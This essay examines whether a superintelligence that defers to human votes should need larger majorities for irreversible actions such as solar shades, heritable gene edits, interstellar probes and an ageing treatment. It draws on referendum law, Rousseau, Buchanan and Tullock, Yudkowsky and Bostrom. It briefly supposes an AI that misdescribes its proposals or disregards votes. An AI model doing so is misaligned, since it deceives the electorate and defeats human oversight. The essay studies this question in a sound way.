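# Should a superintelligence need wider human agreement for actions that cannot be undone?

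## What it means to tie the required agreement to reversibility

Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI use "superintelligence" to mean an AI system far more capable than humans. They disagree about how much such a system should do on its own authority. A deferring superintelligence takes large actions only when humans collectively authorize them. It might be able to cool the planet, alter a gene in every future child or send machines to other stars, but it describes the proposal, waits for the vote and follows the result. Designers of constitutions have long had to decide how many people must agree to an action, and whether that number should go up when nobody will be able to undo the result. A deferring superintelligence raises the same questions on a new scale.

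The reading-group post *Superintelligence 15* summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between a "genie", which carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a "sovereign", which acts autonomously, possibly towards long-range goals. A deferring superintelligence is roughly a genie that takes its commands from an electorate. The post points out that people have to be on hand to give consent, and that things could get very slow if they insist on understanding every decision. They also depend on the AI's own preview of what it will do. A preview of a large and complicated future leaves out nearly everything, and an AI that is wrong about what people value, without knowing how it is wrong, cannot tell which missing detail would have changed their minds. Voting rules don't solve this problem. They matter only if the system describes its proposals honestly, obeys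 the result, and goes by actual votes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a system that would instead do what people would want if they knew and understood more.

Democracies already make some decisions that are hard to undo, but a later parliament can repeal most laws. A superintelligence could prevent such repeals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, predicts that very fast technological change will bring hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Its examples include treaties that AI systems would enforce indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* goes further and argues that AI systems could store a set of values with digital error correction, in many places at once, so that it would survive unchanged for millions or billions of years unless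 a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action destroyed every copy. One of the values it lists is that civilization should keep making decisions democratically. A permanent action could therefore be purely political, such as adopting a constitution that nobody can ever amend.

### Thresholds, and what they are a share of

A threshold is the share of votes, or of the electorate, that a proposal needs to pass. A simple majority is more than half of the votes cast. Under unanimity, a single No stops the proposal. A supermajority is any threshold between these two, such as 60% or two thirds. When a proposal fails, the status quo continues, meaning that things go on as they would have without the vote. Simple majority gives both sides the same weight, and every higher threshold favours the status quo. At two thirds, one No cancels two Yes votes, and at 90% it cancels nine.

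A required level of agreement is ambiguous until someone says what it is a percentage of. Suppose 60% of the electorate votes, and 60% of them vote Yes. The proposal wins comfortably on votes cast, with the support of 36% of the electorate. If the rule required support from half the electorate, the proposal would fail, because at that turnout it would need 83% of the votes cast. A rule requiring two thirds of the electorate would be impossible to meet at that turnout, even if everyone who voted said Yes.

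For the March 1979 referendum on Scottish devolution (a measure of self-government within the United Kingdom), the British parliament required 40% of the electorate to vote Yes. Yes won 51.6% of the valid votes on a turnout of just under 64%, which was about 33% of registered voters. *The Referendum on Separation for Scotland*, by the Scottish Affairs Committee, records that devolution did not proceed. Hansard (1978), the official record of parliamentary debates, lists an amendment that would have replaced "entitled to vote" with "voting". If the figure had stayed at 40%, that change would have made the condition meaningless, since any winning side already has more than 40% of the votes cast. Another amendment listed there would have raised the threshold to 60%. If that threshold had still applied to the whole electorate, Yes would have needed about 94% of the votes cast at the 1979 turnout.

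If a proposal needs the support of a set share of the whole electorate, staying at home has the same effect as voting No. A turnout quorum, which voids the vote if too few people take part, can make staying at home more effective than voting No. The Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) gives the example of an electorate in which 48% favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% intend to abstain. With a 50% quorum, the opponents lose if they vote, because turnout reaches 53%. If they stay at home, turnout is 48% and the proposal fails, although every vote cast is a Yes. The code advises against both rules in principle, but for matters of fundamental constitutional significance it accepts either a minimum share of registered voters or a supermajority of the votes cast.

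That exception depends on importance, and people usually make the argument in those terms. Pongou and Tondji (2020), in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, describe it as a general argument that policies of differing complexity or importance call for different voting rules. But importance is different from permanence. A tax reform can affect every household and be repealed after the next election, while felling one very old tree matters to few people but can't be undone. Here, a graduated rule means one whose threshold rises as the authorized action becomes harder to undo, whatever its size.

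### When an action counts as irreversible

*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a literature review, found that researchers sometimes use "irreversible" categorically, to mean a final end, and sometimes relative to a scale of time or space. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses the relative sense. Under its definition, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014), a changed state is irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery would take significantly longer than the change itself took. Most aspects of climate change caused by carbon dioxide meet this definition because the gas stays in the atmosphere for so long.

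The panel's definition does not transfer directly to a deferring superintelligence. It counts only recovery through natural processes, and a superintelligence might well be able to repair what nature cannot. It also compares the speed of recovery with the speed of the damage, so a change that took two hundred years to happen and would take two hundred more to fade counts as reversible, even though that recovery does little for people alive in between. For voting purposes, it seems better to set a fixed time and cost. An action would then count as irreversible if nobody could undo its main effects within that time and at that cost.

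A middle category between reversible and irreversible requires two sets of limits on the time and money needed to undo an action. As an arbitrary example, the tight limits could be five years and the price of the original action, and the loose limits fifty years and ten times that price. An action is reversible if people can undo its main effects within the tight limits, costly to reverse if they can do so only within the loose limits, and irreversible if they cannot do so even within the loose limits. The word "main" is necessary because every action uses up time that nobody gets back, so without it every action would be irreversible. Whether anyone can measure these things before the vote is a separate problem.

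### What an open choice is worth

The usual reason for treating permanent actions differently is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. For example, a family moves to another city for a job and does not know whether it will stay. If they sell their old house now and later come back, buying a similar one will cost them £50,000 in fees and higher prices. If they let the house for a year and then decide, they end up £8,000 worse off than if they had sold at once. With a 40% chance of coming back, keeping the house saves them £20,000 on average, which is more than the £8,000 cost of waiting. With a 10% chance, it saves only £5,000 on average, so they should sell. If the year will teach them nothing about whether they want to stay, they would spend the £8,000 for no benefit.

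*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026), a theoretical paper on votes that run over time, derives two tests with the same logic. Write B for the expected gain from waiting until the deadline, κ for the smallest loss from any further wait, and n for the time left, so that the loss from waiting to the end is κn. Deciding now is best if B is smaller than κ, and waiting is best if B is larger than κn. If B falls between κ and κn, neither test gives an answer. Irreversibility alone is therefore never enough to show that a group should wait, because the size of κ matters just as much.

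*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) derives a voting threshold from option value. It models a society that votes repeatedly on whether to stay, which leaves the question open, or leave, which ends it. In any period, each person either gains or loses by leaving, and by the same amount. If the society could return later, a planner who counted everyone's welfare equally would leave whenever more than half of the people gained. If it cannot return, staying has an option value, and the planner leaves only when the share of gainers exceeds one half by at least that value. The permanent choice therefore requires a larger majority in this model, but how real voters would behave under such a rule is a separate question.

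### A schedule and three proposals

The schedule below is invented for illustration, and there is no particular reason to choose 90% over 85%. It divides irreversible actions by whether anyone can opt out of them. The last column gives the share of the electorate that votes for a proposal when it just passes at 60% turnout.

| Class of action | Working test | Threshold (votes cast) | Share of electorate at 60% turnout |
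|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | People can undo the main effects within five years, for no more than the action cost | More than 50% | Just over 30% |
| Costly to reverse | They can do so within fifty years, for up to ten times the cost | Two thirds | 40% |
| Irreversible, with a way out | They cannot, but some people or places can stay outside it | 90% | 54% |
| Irreversible for everyone | They cannot, and nobody can stay outside it | Unanimity | 60% |

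Even unanimity, on votes cast, leaves 40% of the electorate unheard.

Now suppose the superintelligence puts forward three proposals and each gets 78% of the votes.

A climate intervention that can be switched off may count as reversible at first but not later. One example is a shade in orbit that dims sunlight slightly and that its operators can fold away. If temperatures would return to their old course within a few years of folding it, the action is reversible and passes easily. But if the world goes on emitting carbon dioxide under the shade for forty years, folding it away would quickly bring back all the warming it had held off, so nobody would dare to do it. Voting against the shade also has lasting consequences, since the warming from those emissions is itself mostly irreversible by the climate panel's definition.

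The genome proposal is harder to classify. The superintelligence offers prospective parents a heritable change that protects their descendants against some disease. If it keeps a record of the original sequence, a later generation could edit its own children back, perhaps within fifty years. If the main effect is on the DNA, the change is costly to reverse, and 78% agreement exceeds the required two thirds. But the people born in the meantime will have lived their whole lives with the change, and those who never have it edited back will pass it on. If the main effect is on them, the action is irreversible with a way out for parents who decline, and 78% falls well short of the required 90%. The same vote therefore passes or fails depending on the classification, the decision made before the vote about how reversible the action is and so which threshold applies.

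Launching self-replicating probes is about as permanent as an action can be. The probes would settle other star systems, build copies of themselves there and send those further on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output, and that they could reach the nearest ten star systems in around a decade. It also suggests that whoever holds a star system could defend it comparatively easily, in which case the first allocation of star systems would stay fixed indefinitely. If humanity changed its mind a year after launch, a recall signal travelling at the speed of light would reach a star ten light-years away about eleven months after the probe had arrived and started building, and it would work only on a probe designed to obey it.

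So the probes need unanimity, which means 78% is far too low and even 99.9% would not be enough. If three billion people vote and one in a million marks the wrong box, there will be three thousand No votes even if everyone meant to vote Yes. Unanimity is hard but sometimes possible among a few dozen delegates, but requiring it of billions of individual voters amounts to a ban, and anyone who writes that requirement into a schedule should probably say so.

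### Where the disagreement lies

There are three main views on how to handle permanent proposals. The first is to require more agreement the more permanent the action is. In *Britain's Democratic Failure*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff (2024) argues along these lines that radical change should need a mandate that can survive the normal swings of elections. The second is to keep a simple majority for all decisions because, as Moldovanu and Rosar note, a supermajority rule lets a minority impose the status quo on a majority that may want change. The third is to postpone permanent actions or spread the decision over time. For example, in *Brexit Dynamic Voting with an Irreversible Option*, Moldovanu and Rosar examine a mechanism in which the irreversible choice has to win in two consecutive periods.

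Much of the disagreement is about whether the status quo is a safe place to wait. If it is, blocking a good proposal only delays its benefits, while passing a bad one does permanent damage, so it looks sensible to make proposals harder to pass than to block. If the status quo is itself doing permanent damage, as in the climate case, that difference shrinks or reverses. People also disagree about how useful waiting would be. Those who expect to learn a great deal in twenty years put a high value on keeping the option open, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that events may move too fast for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

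The graduated rule faces two further problems of its own. It works only if someone can tell before the vote which actions are reversible, and only if people trust whoever makes that judgment, because in a vote like the genome one the classification decides the result. The rule must also deal with splitting, which means reaching a permanent result through steps that each count as reversible. For example, voters could renew a shade by simple majority every five years for forty years, while emissions continue, without ever voting on it as a permanent decision.

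## The case for thresholds that rise with permanence

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in "Voting," a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), that a state can set its threshold anywhere between a majority of one and unanimity. He thought the required majority should move closer to unanimity as a question becomes graver, but could be smaller when the question is urgent. If an assembly has to decide at once, a single extra vote should be enough.

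These rules make more sense given what Rousseau thought a vote was for. In his view, citizens vote to judge whether a proposal fits the general will, the will they share as members of one state, rather than to say what each of them would like. The count settles the question, and anyone who loses the vote was wrong about it. If so, a lopsided result is better evidence than a close one, and it is reasonable to require a more lopsided result when more is at stake. Rousseau also knew that unanimity can be worthless. He recalls the Roman senators who cursed Vitellius while Otho was emperor, making a deafening noise so that Vitellius, if he ever took over, would not know what each of them had said. A 99% vote for a superintelligence's proposal would be reassuring only if people had felt free to oppose it.

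Rousseau raises the threshold with the gravity of a question rather than its permanence, and his rule for grave questions conflicts with his rule for urgent ones whenever a question is both. He thinks the best threshold comes from combining the two rules but doesn't explain how. A graduated rule follows only half of his advice because it ignores urgency. The schedule in the previous section sets the same 90% threshold whether people have a week to decide or a century.

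Rousseau reserves unanimity for one decision, the social compact that founds the state. The founders can reach unanimity because people who object can stay out of the compact. They are not bound by it and become "foreigners among citizens". Once the state exists, living in its territory counts as consent, and the majority binds everyone. The schedule requires unanimity for actions that nobody can stay out of, so Rousseau's solution is not available for them.

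The mathematician Condorcet might seem to be another early supporter of such thresholds. In his 1785 essay, he asked when we can be sure enough that the majority decision of an assembly or tribunal is true, according to the encyclopedia entry *Condorcet, Marquis de (1743–1794)*. Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, reports that he used the fraction 144,767/144,768 to express the acceptable risk of a false conviction. If that fraction is the chance that a conviction is sound, he accepted about one false conviction in 145,000.

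Such a standard becomes a voting rule if we assume that each juror independently reaches the right verdict nine times in ten, and that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. Each extra vote to convict then multiplies the odds of guilt by nine, so a lead of six votes meets the standard. But on the same assumptions, a lead of six would also be enough among a billion voters, and nobody would accept that as a mandate for anything permanent. The encyclopedia entry attributes the essay's long neglect partly to its unverifiable assumptions about how often people are right.

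The fraction is a standard for convicting people and does not depend on how permanent the sentence is. The *Editors' Introduction* to Condorcet's political writings notes that he opposed the death penalty on principle, but opposing a penalty is different from demanding a larger majority for it. None of this evidence shows that he advocated a graduated rule.

### Two costs that pull in opposite directions

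In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out a method for choosing a threshold. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* asks which voting rule a self-interested person would pick before knowing which future votes they will win. The answer depends on two costs.

The external cost is the present value (what future sums are worth today) of the losses this person expects from other people's decisions. It is highest if any single member can order the whole group to act. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can have their own street repaired and property taxes cover the bill. Each resident gets a smoother street but pays only a fraction of its price, so the town spends too much on roads. If two residents must agree, fewer such repairs are approved. The external cost keeps falling as the required number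 rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because the person can then veto any harmful decision.

Reaching agreement takes more time and effort as the threshold rises, and the increase is steepest near unanimity. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, attributes this to bargaining. If a proposal needs only a majority and one supporter demands too much, the others can recruit someone else. If it needs everybody, each person can block it and so has a reason to hold out for a bigger share of the gains. In some towns, 20% of the nearby property owners can block a change to the permitted use of a plot. Getting the other 80% to accept the change, even tacitly, is much easier than getting all of them to accept it. When people fail to reach an agreement, they also lose the benefits it would have brought.

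The best threshold minimizes C + D, where C is the external cost and D is the cost of reaching agreement. At that threshold, requiring one more person to agree would raise D by as much as it lowers C. Half of the votes has no special status in this theory. Buchanan and Tullock see little reason to prefer 51% to 49%, and they think anyone who does should show that C or D changes abruptly at the midpoint.

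### How permanence moves the best threshold

Permanence affects C because C is a present value, though Buchanan and Tullock do not discuss this directly. At an interest rate of 3%, a loss of £100 a year is worth about £458 today if it lasts five years, and about £3,333 if it never ends. So if voters can undo a bad action after five years, they lose roughly a seventh of what they would if it were permanent. The numbers in this table are invented, apart from that factor of seven. Bold type marks the smallest total in each case.

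| Threshold | Cost of reaching agreement | Expected loss, undone after five years | Total | Expected loss, permanent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 10 | 20 | **30** | 140 | 150 |
| 60% | 18 | 14 | 32 | 98 | 116 |
| 75% | 33 | 8 | 41 | 56 | 89 |
| 90% | 60 | 3 | 63 | 21 | **81** |
| 100% | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% increases the burden of reaching agreement by 27. The benefit is only 5 for the reversible action but 35 for the permanent one, so the increase is worthwhile only for the permanent action. Requiring unanimity for the permanent action would add another 21 to the benefit but another 340 to the burden, so even that action should not need everyone's consent.

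How a long loss compares with a permanent one depends heavily on the interest rate. At 3%, a loss that lasts fifty years is 77% as bad as a permanent one, so there is little reason to put "costly to reverse" and "irreversible" in separate classes. At 1%, it is only 39% as bad. Anyone who wants a much higher threshold for permanent actions than for actions whose effects last fifty years therefore has to care more about the distant future than a 3% rate implies, or rely on option value.

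The table also shows that permanence is only one way to make a loss large. If the damage were seven times as large each year but ended after five years, the numbers in the "permanent" column would be the same. Buchanan and Tullock write about severity, and they expect people to insist on near-unanimity where the group could do them serious damage, for example by taking away their property rights. Their theory supports a higher threshold for severe temporary harm as well as for permanent harm. A rule based only on reversibility would allow severe temporary harm on a simple majority.

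A more serious difficulty is that the harm from a failed proposal can be permanent too. *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, counts a failure to act together as a loss, because it leaves in place a harm that people could have removed. If that harm is permanent, permanence also raises the figures in the agreement column. In the extreme case, where that column consists entirely of permanently lost benefits, both columns for the permanent action grow by a factor of seven and the best threshold is again just over 50%.

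The argument for a higher threshold works only where blocked proposals can be reconsidered later without much loss. The probes can probably wait, since most of the stars will still be there, but a climate intervention may not be able to if the ice sheets are melting in the meantime. More generally, supporters of simple majority deny that the status quo deserves extra protection.

The theory also assumes that people cannot tell in advance which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that the theory has little relevance to a society split into lasting groups, with one of them clearly dominant. A world electorate could resemble such a society on some questions. Farmers in the hottest countries and farmers in the coldest can probably guess how they would vote on dimming the sun, and would choose a voting rule that favors their side.

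Buchanan and Tullock point out that laws that treat everyone alike reduce the damage a majority can do to particular people, and so reduce the need for broad agreement. A superintelligence could also make agreement easier to reach by drafting compromises that nobody else had thought of. If it halved every number in the agreement column, the best threshold for the reversible action would rise from just over 50% to 60%, and the one for the permanent action would stay at 90%. But people would still have a reason to hold out for more, unless the system could tell real objections from pretended ones.

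### Yudkowsky's rules for preventing and steering

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI do what people would want if they knew and understood more and were the kind of people they wish they were. The AI would act only where those wishes agree. People would not vote at first, though Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over once their decisions match what they would want on reflection. Even without voting, he had to decide how much agreement an action should need.

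His measure of agreement depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak and confused one held by 60%. Arbital gives the example of animal welfare. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposed hurting them should be able to prevent it.

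In Yudkowsky's proposal, the system needs less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. It needs the least to rule out a narrow set of possible futures and the most to steer humanity into a narrow set. Yudkowsky wants the system to be "conservative about saying “yes,” and listen carefully for “no.”" He imagines an 80% chance that people in the far future will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. That chance may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

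Where people's wishes diverge or depend on choices they have not yet made, the system should leave options open and wait. Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that when a person's wishes could develop in several ways, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not choose between them. If predictions of those wishes become too chaotic, he wants an early system to stop guessing and leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut itself down.

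### Narrow outcomes and permanent ones

Yudkowsky's scale measures how narrow an outcome is, while a graduated rule measures how hard it is to undo. A constitution that nobody can ever amend scores high on both, because it commits humanity to a small set of futures and nobody can get the others back. A proposal to put everyone on Earth on the same new calendar for five years seems to score high only on Yudkowsky's scale, because the outcome is very specific but people can drop it afterwards. Most of this difference disappears if one looks at the whole future instead of the next five years, since nearly everything that was possible before the trial is still possible after it. Measured this way, an action can narrow the future a lot only if people cannot undo it.

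However, some irreversible actions hardly narrow the future at all. Suppose the superintelligence offers to deflect an asteroid that would otherwise hit the Earth in ten years and kill everyone. Once the asteroid has gone past, nobody can take the decision back. Under the schedule, this would count as irreversible for everyone and require unanimity, so a single voter could block it and everyone would die. Yudkowsky's rules handle this case much better, because they would require only fairly modest agreement for an action that prevents one terrible outcome and leaves almost everything else open.

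A defender of the graduated rule can answer that voters should compare what happens if the proposal passes with what happens if it fails, and that extinction is harder to undo than survival. This answer is sensible, but it changes the rule, because the threshold would then depend on which outcome is harder to undo. A proposal to prevent something permanent might need only a simple majority.

Narrowness is hard to measure because there is no agreed way to count possible futures, whereas years and costs at least have units. The line between preventing and steering also depends on how an action is described, because preventing every form of government except one is the same as imposing that one. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by requiring more agreement the more a prohibition rules out, but someone still has to judge how much it rules out.

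### Why he took the rules out of the starting design

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky moved the rules about agreement from the initial dynamic, the process that first works out what people want, to what he calls a "Nice Place to Live", a set of rules that people might then choose to live under. He had decided that he was confusing the two.

He worried that if large changes need a great deal of agreement from the start, humanity may be stuck with whatever the programmers happened to write. A requirement to compromise is especially hard to remove, because people have to compromise over how to remove it. He was happy for people to compromise on ordinary rules, but not on the rules for making rules. He said the starting design should not have "already taken one-way steps".

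This was only a partial withdrawal. He would let the rules back into the starting design if they did not create inertia or "require unrealistic unanimity to leap to better meta-rules". He also left the original passage in the paper and warned that he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005. Elsewhere in the paper he discusses writing the successor to the initial dynamic, the step on which everything else depends. He suggests it might be enough to be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on a proposition if the system could predict their wishes perfectly. That level of agreement is well short of the 90% that the schedule requires for an irreversible action with a way out.

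Buchanan and Tullock make the opposite assumption, that people choose their voting rules unanimously. They think this is easier than agreeing on particular policies because nobody knows which rule will favour them. That may be plausible for a group writing its first constitution, but once a rule has been in force for a few decades, people know who gains from it, and Yudkowsky's fear of getting stuck looks more realistic.

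### From collective to individual, but not back

Yudkowsky's dislike of irreversible steps also explains why he starts from humanity's collective wishes. If the system instead gave each person's wishes control over that person's life, its programmers would have to settle in advance who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. Separate individuals would have no way to revise those decisions together, so the programmers would have to get them right the first time. If the system starts from collective wishes, people can later decide to hand power to individuals. Yudkowsky calls the individual starting point "a one-way hatch", and says he would choose it if the hatch opened in the other direction.

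The argument treats humanity as a single decision-maker, but for a minority, the collective starting point may itself be the step that cannot be undone. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80% of people formed one bloc and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the 20%, who could not then vote themselves back in. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting design, because he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", a person who sees the predicted outcome and can stop the system from starting but cannot change what it would do. Buchanan and Tullock's self-interested person would probably find this protection weak and want something close to a veto.

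Applied to voting rules, Yudkowsky's reasoning seems to favour starting with simple majority, because it is easier to change later than a graduated rule. A world electorate that starts with simple majority can adopt a graduated rule whenever 51% of voters want one. If it starts with a graduated rule that takes 90% to amend, just over 10% of voters can keep that rule in place forever. But under simple majority, 51% of voters could launch the probes on the first day, and changing the voting rule later would not bring them back.

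## The case for simple majority, even on permanent questions

People who would keep a simple majority even for something like the probes often start from the idea that a voting rule should not take sides. The mathematician Kenneth May made this idea precise in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). He considered votes between two options and set four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives as follows:

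- Universal domain: the rule produces a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches to the other option, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option and nobody else changes, the result cannot move against that option, and a tie becomes a win for it.

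May proved that simple majority meets all four conditions and that no other rule does.

A two-thirds rule breaks neutrality. If 100 people vote 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, it fails. If all 100 then change their minds, the vote is 40 to 60 and the proposal fails again, although neutrality requires the result to change. The two-thirds rule meets May's other three conditions. "More than half" also breaks neutrality when votes tie, because the proposal fails, whereas May's rule would call it a tie, but this hardly matters in an electorate of billions.

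May also allowed voters to be indifferent, and his version of simple majority compares only the number of people on each side (Hansen 2009). A rule that requires a Yes from half of the whole electorate also breaks neutrality. Under that rule, a proposal with 45 Yes votes, 35 No votes and 20 abstentions fails, and it would still fail if the Yes and No votes were swapped.

Breaking neutrality is a fault only if the two options deserve equal treatment. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* answers critics who rely on May's theorem by arguing that a supermajority rule only needs a justification. People who tend to overeat, for example, sensibly make it harder for themselves to decide to eat. The post also argues that constitutional provisions should face a high threshold because they last a long time and only a supermajority can repeal them. That argument is partly circular, since it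 uses one high threshold to justify another. It works better for the probes, which are permanent for physical reasons. The justification there is that voters can reconsider a No but not a Yes. May's conditions don't capture this difference, because they describe a single vote, not what happens afterwards.

### The chance of getting the result you voted for

Suppose a committee member does not know which motions will come up or how she will feel about them, and expects everyone to vote independently. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved political scientist Douglas Rae's result that simple majority is the only rule that minimizes her chance of being on the losing side. In a committee of five, where each member is as likely to vote Yes as No, she gets the result she voted for 69% of the time under simple majority, 62.5% if four members must agree, and 53% if all five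 must.

In a large electorate like this, the advantage for any one voter is tiny. But in every vote, letting the larger side win disappoints fewer people. If 78% vote for the probes and the proposal fails, 78% of voters are disappointed.

Counting disappointed voters makes sense only if they are all equally disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the Rae–Taylor result assumes that every voter gains 1 from winning and 0 from losing. The encyclopedia also reports that Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) dropped this assumption and found that total welfare is then highest if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake.

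Suppose each supporter would gain the same amount from a proposal, and each opponent would lose k times as much. The proposal then raises total welfare only if the share voting Yes is above k/(1 + k). On this measure, a two-thirds threshold is right if opponents stand to lose twice as much as supporters stand to gain, and a 90% threshold is right if they stand to lose nine times as much. Permanence alone is no reason to expect such an imbalance, since it makes the gains permanent as well as the losses. If supporters have twice as much at stake as opponents, the best threshold is one third.

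*On the Optimal Majority Rule* has a similar result for committees that consider one proposal after another. The best threshold equals the chance that a given member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal. If benefits are spread evenly around the average, the best threshold is one half, a simple majority. It is higher if most people do slightly better than average and a few do terribly. In this model, a high threshold makes sense when a proposal would ruin a few people, whether or not anyone could undo it.

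Unequal stakes are less of a problem for simple majority when strong feelings occur at random on both sides. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* models voters whose preferences vary randomly in strength, and finds that simple majority produces the outcome with the highest total welfare, while supermajority rules do not. But the voters in the model are choosing between two candidates, so it provides little evidence about permanent choices.

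### Schwartzberg's objection

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg thinks a supermajority rule is unfair to voters, even though it satisfies anonymity and so does not favour anyone by name. In *Counting the Many*, she argues that democracies should presume that citizens' judgments are of equal merit, and that a rule that gives some judgments more weight fails to treat people with equal respect. A supermajority rule gives more weight to the judgments of people who prefer the status quo.

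One of her examples is a 2005 referendum in the Canadian province of British Columbia. The province chose 160 citizens almost at random, and they spent months studying electoral systems before proposing a new one. Their proposal won a majority in 77 of 79 districts and 57.7% of the total vote, but it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%. At that threshold, each No vote counted as much as one and a half Yes votes.

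Defenders of supermajorities could answer that anyone is free to vote against a change and so cast the heavier vote. This is a good answer if people switch sides from one vote to the next, but if the same people are always content with how things are, they get the advantage every time. Schwartzberg notes that the minority veto helps powerful people block redistribution, and that US senators used the filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes a supermajority to overcome, against civil rights laws.

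Simple majorities can also harm people. In 2008, 52.3% of California's voters ended same-sex marriage in the state, months after its supreme court had recognized a right to it. Schwartzberg accepts that majority rule can produce injustice, but argues that supermajorities are a poor remedy because they can block an extension of rights as easily as a removal. She traces them back to papal elections, where they replaced unanimity because the electors kept disagreeing. On her account, people first used supermajorities to reach decisions and only later to restrain majorities.

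Schwartzberg accepts that a bias towards one side may be justified in a jury, or for a small set of civil and political rights. In an interview with the CMC Forum, she suggested replacing supermajorities with slower and more complicated procedures for some decisions. The legal scholar Eric Posner finds this inconsistent. In *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, he says she objects to supermajorities because they favour the status quo, and then designs majority procedures that also favour it. He seems right that both favour the status quo. But a majority that keeps its support through a slow procedure eventually wins, whereas one stuck at 57.7% may never win under a supermajority rule.

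Her exception for juries could also support the graduated rule. Juries lean towards acquittal because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. If a mistaken Yes to a permanent action is also worse than a mistaken No, a similar bias towards No is justified. Whether it is worse depends on what happens to people after a No.

### A treatment that arrives ten years late

Suppose a deferring superintelligence develops a treatment for ageing. People can decline it or stop taking it, but a world where hardly anyone grows old would have different families, pensions and politics, and restoring the old arrangements could take decades. The treatment therefore counts as hard to reverse, so it needs a two-thirds majority, or about 67%. In the first vote, 60% support it and it fails. If support then grows by 0.7 percentage points a year, it passes ten years later.

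About 170,000 people die each day worldwide from all causes, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is about 62 million a year, or 620 million in ten years. The treatment would not have prevented all of these deaths, since people also die young, in accidents and from infections. If it could have prevented half, the ten-year delay would cause about 310 million deaths, and if only a tenth, 62 million. A slow rollout does not reduce these numbers much. If the treatment takes twenty years to reach everyone, the delay makes the rollout start and finish ten years later, and about as many people die because of it.

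Nobody can bring these people back, so the main effect of the No vote is irreversible. Yet the rule required 67% to approve the treatment and only 33% to block it. Opponents could already decline the treatment themselves, so they needed this power only to stop other people from having it, perhaps because they feared crowding or a ruling class that never dies.

Bostrom makes a similar point about building superintelligence. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because "the baseline is not safe". In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. If the gain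 were only 20 years instead of 1,360, the threshold would be about 33%.

People could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which that risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. When the logarithm is zero or negative, the best delay is zero. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105. The formula then gives a delay of about nine years for an initial risk of 50%, eight months for 20% and no delay for 5%.

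A ten-year wait can therefore be roughly right, even if it means hundreds of millions of deaths. But under a voting threshold, the length of the wait depends on public opinion rather than on the risk. In the ageing example, the wait lasts ten years because opinion moves by 0.7 points a year, and it would last just as long if researchers had removed every known danger after six months.

Bostrom's numbers count only people who are already alive. Someone who also counts future generations would accept much longer delays, because a ten-year delay matters far less than extinction to people born in a thousand years' time. Bostrom says in a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that finding the best timeline overall would require considering important factors he left out. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Full speed ahead*, where he describes the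 paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That dispute is mostly about how dangerous superintelligence is. The example of the ageing treatment relies only on the more modest claim that people keep dying while others wait.

### A minority opposed to longer lives

In the example, support keeps growing, but in practice it might stop. Some people believe that death is good for us, or that the old should make way for the young. If slightly more than a third of voters firmly hold such a view, a 67% threshold blocks the treatment for as long as they do.

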